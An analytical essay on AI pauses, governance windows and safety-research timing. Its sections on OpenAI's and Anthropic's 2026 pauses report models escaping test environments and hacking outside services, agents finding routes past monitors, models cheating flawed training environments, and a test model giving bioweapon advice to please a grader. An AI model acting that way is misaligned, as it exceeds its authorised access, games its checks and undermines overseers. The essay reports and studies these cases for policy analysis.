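The gap differs on other measures. It was narrow in a ranking of 3D modelling ability, where GPT-6.2 Astra had 1,318 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271. On the usual scale for such rankings, the higher-rated model would win about 57% of direct comparisons. The cost gap was wide, with InfoCity reporting that OpenAI's model was twenty times cheaper to run on Agents' Last Exam. Launch dates are also an imperfect guide, because a company can hold back a finished model. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's hacking abilities at the start of August, four weeks before customers could use it.

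The cost of a pause depends on how much work actually stops and on what the rival does meanwhile. Suppose a leader is L days ahead and halts a share f of its progress for P days, while its rival halts a share g of its own for Q days. Then

lead afterwards = L − fP + gQ

Suppose a developer with a 75-day lead halts all its work for 25 days. Its lead shrinks to 50 days if its rival carries on as before, or to about 60 if the rival stops half its work for three weeks of that period. If both developers stop half their work for the same length of time, the lead doesn't change.

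An eleven-week lead is shorter than most of the pauses that Bostrom's model recommends, so if a developer with that lead paused, its rival would usually overtake it before the pause ended, unless the rival paused too.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. On August 7, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI slowed Astra's release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In June, Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable hacking model.

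OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, is the main account of the pause. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other projects remained paused until they met the new security standard.

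OpenAI learned more about Astra during the delay. On August 7, it thought the model might be at the Critical level. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had run more tests and concluded that it was. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it on September 3, with stronger safeguards and at first only to a limited set of organisations, although a developer that waits to learn whether a system is dangerous usually expects to hold it back if it is.

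OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed the best results in several fields, including software engineering and science. It also described a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself, but if the improvement is real, it is the kind a pause is meant to achieve. The announcement does not say how much of the improvement came from work done during the pause.

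### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI stopped again within three weeks of the launch, halting training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI also stopped using those models internally. Training resumed on October 1.

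During the eleven days, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its systems. Some of these let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw, in the common data compression tool Brotli, could let an attacker run code on other people's systems (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

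Finding this much in eleven days suggests that the early part of a pause can be very productive, as Bostrom assumed, but it does not show that eleven days was enough. On October 22, two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. OpenAI itself decided when its defences were good enough to restart.

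GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came out 47 days after training resumed. OpenAI has not said how much the September halt delayed them, if at all.

### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite view. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules. But on August 31 Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some of its training.

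On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, because an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The cause was similar to OpenAI's. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests.

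Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it kept unreleased models out of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. It also suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring software.

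In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to the training environments it used in production for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Its staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them, and models were learning to cheat on flawed ones. The company found problems in more than 10% of the production environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It still released its safer version of Mythos in June.

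A later experiment by Anthropic suggests that the month was worthwhile. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, and, to satisfy an automatic grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in simulated hacking tests. The comparison supports checking environments before training on them, though Anthropic acknowledges that its checks missed some flawed environments, which may have contributed to the July incidents.

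### Whether pausing cost anyone ground

OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of its progress while Anthropic carried on, OpenAI would have lost a third of an eleven-week lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because both halts were partial and Anthropic was also holding back some of its training in August. In November, OpenAI was still ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the tests described above. Anthropic had said in August that it would not need to pause, and there is no good reason to think its own pause was why it was behind.

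These pauses do not show that a company loses little by pausing. OpenAI says that its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but neither company has published the schedule it would otherwise have followed, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. The two companies also chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. A company that expected to lose its position by pausing would be less likely to pause, so such cases are less likely to be available to study. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both firms as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers moved to a rival. None of these pauses tested what happens when a leader stops nearly everything for several months while its rivals continue.

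Some safeguards keep slowing development after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a company monitored all its computing this way, and progress were proportional to the computing left over, it would lose about two months of progress a year. That is more than twice as much as OpenAI lost in its two halts combined. The monitoring covers only some of the company's work, and the computing power it needs varies, but a developer worried about its lead should probably worry more about permanent safeguards than about brief pauses.

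The companies also learned of each other's decisions late. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the pause had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own when most of the training had already resumed. OpenAI restarted after its second halt on October 1 but didn't say so until October 23, so a rival matching the pause could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training. The players in the experiment saw each other's moves as soon as both had chosen. Companies that don't see each other's moves can't reliably match each other's restraint, even if they want to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than separate decisions by each company, and Anthropic has called for a coordinated mechanism of that kind.

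A pause may also set a company back further as its models improve. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates as "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. The September halt stopped OpenAI's staff from using their best models as well as from training them. The more a company's researchers rely on such models, the more of its research a similar halt would stop, and the faster it would fall behind a rival that kept using its own.

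## How opportunities to govern AI close and reopen

A governance window is a period in which governments can still make rules or agreements on a technology without an unacceptable burden. Governments have less control over when they can regulate AI companies than OpenAI and Anthropic had over when to resume work they had stopped themselves. The industry grows while ministers gather evidence, so a rule that would be easy to impose this year may be difficult to impose or useless in five years.

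### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of how these opportunities close in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments can easily steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, firms and customers have organised themselves around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 a government could have changed how people built and used cars without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution that followed.

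*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that knowledge comes late because a young technology keeps changing and its effects show only once people use it widely. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), treats the dilemma as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it. "Trade-off" is a better description than "dilemma" because both knowledge and control come in degrees. The United States passed a national car-safety law in 1966 and strict exhaust limits in 1970, when Americans already owned about 100 million vehicles. Manufacturers could still fit seat belts and cleaner engines, but nobody could cheaply move the suburbs that the car had made possible.

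A small calculation shows how the trade-off works. Give the licensing law the same odds and stakes as the developer's decision to publish, so that passing it today is worth 28 on average. As ministers learn, they draft it better, and the chance of good climbs from 60% towards 90%, with nearly two-thirds of the improvement coming in the first year. Meanwhile the industry becomes harder to change, and the law's effect, good or bad, shrinks at a rate of 25% a year. A law passed after t years is then worth

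e^(−0.25t) × (82 − 54e^(−t))

The law is worth the most, 49, after a wait of about 14 months. If the industry hardens twice as fast, the best wait falls to about eight months. If ministers instead learn at a fifth of the speed, the best wait is about ten months, and waiting adds less than 2 to the law's value. So a government that learns slowly gains little by waiting, even when the opportunity to act lasts for years.

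### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls AI's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". It warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned with losing control, but the evidence dilemma also includes the harm people suffer during the wait.

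Both versions assume that waiting produces knowledge, but Bengio's team give reasons to doubt it will do so quickly. Models increasingly behave as if they can tell a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss a dangerous ability before release. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before they regulate AI. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published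 an account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Calls for more research can also be a way to delay regulation, as they were for the tobacco industry.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments,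 incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues set their high bar only for highly committal policy, and they also favour incident reporting and monitoring. They don't say what role regulators should play in it, whereas Casper and colleagues want the law to require companies to report. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the article's seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to industry, which is a reason to read the article carefully but doesn't refute it.

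The case for process rules is weaker on how much they would burden companies. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring some companies to register practically negligible beside the risks from AI, and point out that large developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but they do not measure the burden. Since they wrote, companies, states and Congress have fought hardest over these rules.

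### Dependence on the technology

Collingridge described the most familiar way an opportunity to govern a technology closes. People come to rely on a product, firms redesign their work around it, and investors sink money into it, so restricting it hurts more people than it would have earlier. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio's team wrote. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. A country with few users can still shape how its schools and hospitals adopt AI, though it has little influence over how developers build the models.

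Dependence on AI also raises the estimated cost of regulating it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Whatever the true number, such estimates grow with expected adoption, so the same rule looks more expensive every year.

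But wide use also gives more people a reason to want rules. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 American elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Few politicians could have won votes on the subject when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Dependence on AI makes rules more disruptive but can also make them more popular, and it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

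### Models that nobody can recall

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, suddenly closes an opportunity to govern it, because anyone who has a copy can run the model. Bengio's team note that developers cannot recall such a model, that users can strip out its safeguards more easily, and that nobody can monitor what they do with it. A law passed afterward can still punish misuse but cannot restore the developer's control over the model.

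One release or theft is enough to end a government's chance of keeping an AI capability private. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that the government would rather keep private, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of publishing the weights or having them stolen. The chance that all ten models stay private is then 60% after one year and 21% after three. If some of these developers are abroad, the government cannot remove the danger by legislating quickly at home.

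However, the loss applies to one model at a time. Ministers who missed the chance to control this year's model can still write rules for next year's, and can restrict other things an attacker would need, such as dangerous pathogens. How much they have lost therefore depends on what the released model can do. If it can help a novice make a weapon, it will still be able to do so after better models have replaced it for ordinary purposes.

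### Shifting bargaining positions

Agreements between countries can fail because the parties' strength is changing. The standard example is the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. Inspectors would enforce the rules, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. The United Nations commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

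The disagreement over whether inspection or disarmament should come first reflected the two sides' positions. The American sequence would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while the United States still held the only bombs, whereas the Soviet sequence would have required the United States to give up that advantage before it could inspect other countries.

Disagreement about the future can make such a bargain impossible even when both sides would benefit from one. Suppose two countries are dividing a prize worth 100. With no agreement, the leader would get 90 if its lead lasted and 50 if the other country caught up, and racing would reduce each side's payoff by 10. If the laggard thinks it has an 80% chance of catching up, it expects 32 from refusing a deal. If the leader agrees with that estimate, it expects 48, so both would benefit from any deal that gives the laggard between 32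 and 52. But if the leader thinks the chance is only 20%, it expects 72 and will offer no more than 28, which the laggard will refuse. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took three.

The world may not have had a real chance to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1946. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may never have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) thought that secrecy did harm and that officials mostly muddled through. They also found that radical schemes for control can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. An offer of control can therefore look like an opportunity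 even when neither side expects an agreement.

### When one law blocks others

A government can also lose its chance because another government legislates first. In the United States, federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI, so states have passed their own. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Federal politicians have since proposed several ways to override these laws.

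| Proposal | What states could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Moratorium in a 2025 budget bill | Regulate AI for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Place new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in outline in November 2026 | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones, while stronger rules would stand |

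None of these is law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The three-year freeze comes from the draft described in Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order also directs the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflict with national policy. Alan Butler, who runs the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

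Federal pressure can stop or weaken state AI laws even if Butler is right. In Utah, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "an unfixable bill", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

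The FRONTIER Act is the closest Congress has come to a statute. As introduced by Rep. Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly audits and report serious incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. In return, states could not add new duties of those three kinds. The summary cites California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what this clause targets. Because these are process rules, states would lose the power to demand evidence that federal officials had not asked for. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No federal body could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so no other agency could act if this power proved too narrow.

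Whether a federal override of state laws closes an opportunity to govern AI depends on what rules come with it. Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, told a panel in December 2026 that companies need one harmonised approach, and that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of states where compliance is too hard. His concern is reasonable, and a strong federal law would also protect people in states that would never have passed one. Fiefia replied that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objected to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If a law's effect shrinks at 25% a year, as in the licensing example, a state that has to wait three years loses just over half of its law's potential effect.

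### How windows reopen

A second chance to regulate AI can come quickly, as it did in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and let the state sue over serious harm. He said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of academics for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

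The second law is narrower, leaving out the shutdown requirement and consisting mostly of process rules, the kind that Casper and colleagues say a government need not wait to adopt. So the year's delay left California without the substantive half of the original bill, at least for now. Supporters of SB 1047 will see that as a loss, while Newsom would probably say the state avoided a mistake.

Nuclear diplomacy reopened in the same partial way. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. By then five countries had the bomb, and the treaty recognized all five as nuclear-weapon states, whereas Baruch's plan would have left no country with the bomb.

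Elections and accidents can both reopen opportunities to govern AI. Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to reintroduce it. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan then rewrote the override clause of the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. PYMNTS reports in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* that governors of both parties have asked for something similar, with Washington overseeing national risks and states governing how people use AI. The new majorities, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto.

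The AI break-ins of July 2026 also gave legislators a new argument. Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from a test environment when she and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill had already grown out of the June draft, and the incident made people listen to it. This is one reason for a government to build expertise before it needs to make rules. By December, the effects in Congress included a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a plan to add wider incident reporting to Trahan's bill, but Congress had not passed a statute. In September, the United States had also announced talks with China and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents.

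Legislators can also use a reopened opportunity to weaken regulation, as Colorado's did with an AI law they had already passed. The next Congress could undo whatever this one enacts.

### Warnings of a last chance

People who want a law passed often warn that there will be no other opportunity. "The window to get AI policy right is closing", said Representative Scott Peters in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office. Four months later Congress had not passed the bill. The delay had improved the bill for those who want strong state laws, but the July version may have been the best offer that companies hoping for a single national standard will get. People who warn that the window is closing therefore need to specify whose opportunity they mean.

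The warning also needs to include what will be left after the option is lost, because this changes the break-even chance of survival. With the developer's numbers, the break-even was 47% if losing the option left nothing, and 68% if it led to harm worth 40. If a government's window will probably reopen for a narrower law, as it did in California, and this fallback is worth 20, the break-even falls to 20%.

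The reason an opportunity closes matters more than the urgency of the warnings about it. A bill that runs out of time in one legislative session usually has a successor, which still has some value. Once a dangerous model's weights are released, they cannot be recalled, and the world may be worse off than if the government had acted. A missed treaty falls in between, because a later one may have to accept whatever the parties have built in the meantime. Campaigners overstate their case when they describe a missed vote as if it were as irreversible as a release of weights.

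The record of reopened windows is also a biased sample, because it covers only a few years of AI policy in which no irreversible disaster has occurred. California lost a year between the two bills, and little seems to have gone wrong as a result. A year's delay could do far more harm if it came just before developers built a system that no later law could restrain. Expecting such systems soon is a better reason to believe last-chance warnings than anything in the history of state legislation.

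### The price of an early rule

One drawback of acting on every warning is that rules written early may not fit later technology, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, banning a few uses and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. It had no provisions for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating the Act. They then added separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, and the Act became law in 2024.

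Because European lawmaking was slow, the AI Act was not already out of date when it passed. If the Parliament and governments had agreed within a year, they would have passed a comprehensive AI law that did not cover general-purpose models, which were about to become the center of debate, and would have had to amend it almost at once. Legislators in any country who act early run this risk, and most cannot count on a lucky delay.

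The EU set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties before it knew whether anyone could meet it. The technical standards for complying with the duties were late. In July 2026, days before the deadline, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

However, starting early gave Europe many ways to learn about AI that other governments lacked. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their fifteen process rules. They judged that the European Union had nine in full and five in part, while Britain and Canada had one each. European officials could therefore begin collecting information about general-purpose models in August 2025, when the duties covering those models took effect, and could correct the high-risk rules without starting again.

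The postponement still hurt companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026. They gained nothing over firms that had guessed the date would slip, and every firm now has a reason to guess that the December 2027 date will slip too.

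## Short AI timelines and the time left for research

California got a second chance to regulate AI a year after its first attempt failed, but a research team that is still working when powerful AI arrives may not get one. The team can estimate how much time it has from AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. Timelines matter most to people who fund or carry out AI safety research, which is research on how to stop powerful AI from doing harm, because they want results before the systems exist.

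### Work that money cannot hurry

A funder can save this year's money and spend it next year with interest, but can't do the same with a researcher's time. Much research also consists of steps that must be done in order. A team that wants to know whether a model conceals its aims has to build a way of detecting concealment, test it, and use the results to design a better one. Extra staff can run several tests at once, but they can't design the better method until the tests have finished.

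Suppose a safety project takes three years and is useful only if it finishes before powerful AI arrives. If the yearly hazard of arrival is 25%, the project has a 0.47 probability of finishing in time. If the hazard is 3%, the probability is 0.91. Starting two years late lowers these probabilities to 0.29 and 0.86. In relative terms, the delay reduces the chance of success by almost two-fifths in the first case and about 6% in the second.

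Hiring makes up for only part of the lost time. If two years of a three-year research project consist of steps that must be done in sequence, the project will take at least two years even with unlimited staff.

| Start | Staff | Chance of finishing if AI arrives at 25% a year | Chance at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Ordinary | 47% | 91% |
| Now | Unlimited | 61% | 94% |
| In two years | Ordinary | 29% | 86% |
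| In two years | Unlimited | 37% | 89% |

At either rate, a late team with unlimited staff has a worse chance than an ordinary team that starts today. The gap is small at 3%, so a funder who expects AI to take decades has time to look for a better project first. At that rate, an ordinary team's project that starts in two years has to be worth only 6% more than today's to justify the wait, compared with 65% more at the 25% rate. These figures somewhat exaggerate the harm from delay, because half-finished research usually has some value.

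### Which work should come first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked when work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people can aim their work better when the danger is close. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another danger mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have helped more.

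Other kinds of work do more good early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if someone notices soon, and early training is useful for more years. Recruitment compounds because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also gave what he called serial depth, work whose stages must follow one another, as a reason to start early. He was less sure of this because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

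He concluded that the next decade should go largely to setting direction, training and recruiting, with most research on specific dangers left until later. He guessed that doing specific research immediately could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as doing it later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or earn the subject academic respect.

That advice relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher expected it by 2050. Suppose an hour of recruiting today yields ten hours of research in ten years. If powerful AI arrives at a rate of 3% a year, an average of 7.4 of those hours come before it does, so recruiting is much better than an hour of research now. At 25% a year, only 0.8 of an hour comes before it, so doing the research now is slightly better. The decade Ord had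 in mind ended in 2024, so anyone who follows the advice today should first replace the survey with a current forecast.

### How fast to spend

Funders can earn interest on money they don't spend yet, which gives them another reason for patience. Michael Dickens built a simple model of how fast to spend in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, all safety donors act as one, and once a decade they decide how much of their capital to spend on research and how much to invest. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, they can use their remaining money, and otherwise everyone dies. They don't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough.

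If the median date for AGI is around 2050, as surveys suggested when Dickens wrote, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. If the median is a century away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. An earlier version assumed that money left over after AGI had no value. The best rates in that version were much higher, sometimes reaching the whole budget, but shorter timelines still meant faster spending.

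The most doubtful assumption Dickens lists is that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. Donors who waited until the final year before AGI would be too late to fund a three-year project, so the model probably understates the case for spending early. When a commenter asked what would happen if people were scarcer than money, Dickens tried assuming that the field had 1% of the workers it needed and could grow by 20% a year. The best plan was then to do nothing but expand the workforce until 2050, the median date for AGI, which leaves an even chance that AGI arrives before anyone has started the research. He was not sure that he had modelled labour correctly.

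Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, treat the problem in more detail. Their funder buys two things, safety research and influence over the people who build AI. With Cook's central guesses for the inputs, the stocks of money M, research R and influence I change as follows:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x and y are yearly spending on research and influence, r is the return on invested money, and c is the influence a dollar buys, which falls as more groups compete for influence. Research loses 3% of its value a year as methods go out of date. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years.

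The funder chooses x and y to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, which is

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives at time t and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. The last factor allows for other disasters that would make the work pointless. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last achieve little again.

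Because the exponent is 0.3, doubling the research budget speeds up research by only 23%. If we ignore the slow loss of old results, doing three years of research in one year would take 39 times the yearly budget and cost 13 times as much in total.

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
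|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%. When safety is hard, a funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve if AGI is near, but if AGI is far off, it does better to save until it can afford to get there. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39% if safety is moderately hard and the median AGI date is 2030, but by less than 2% if safety is hard and the median date is 2050.

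They also tried making research more expensive as it accumulates, to represent a field in which progress depends on a few people solving a few problems in order. To their surprise, the best spending rate went up. Even in this version, enough money can always speed up research. If some steps take a fixed time whatever the budget, a funder has more reason to start early but less reason to spend large sums at once.

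The same doubt applies to their result about a warning. If funders learn that AGI is six months away, and can spend a tenth of their money in that time, their chance of success rises by 36%. This assumes that they can find useful projects that take less than six months.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats research done by others, because a funder's schedule hardly matters if academia solves the problem first. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He based the funder's wealth and its growth on an estimate of $32.3 billion for the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. More than half of that belonged to cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed the following month. In the model, halving the starting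 money cuts the funder's discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%.

The timeline inputs are also out of date. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the median date for AGI at 2040, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before 2030. The table's columns are now more useful as 8, 18 and 28 years until AGI than as dates. A funder who expects AGI around 2034 can use the first column, but the table doesn't cover one who expects it in 2028.

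In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much a better forecast would help a funder by comparing a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who was almost sure of the later forecast and correctly switched to the earlier one raised its chance of success by 40%, and a correct switch the other way raised it by 20%. Moving by less than ten percentage points between the two forecasts gained almost nothing, as did moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either. If these guesses are roughly right, a better forecast mainly helps funders who are very confident and wrong, and a funder who is already unsure has little reason to wait for one before choosing a spending schedule.

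### Forecasts at the end of 2026

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that by February 2025 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was mid-2030. That was ten years earlier than the date Cook had used. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over its own development, then revised its forecasts several times during 2026.

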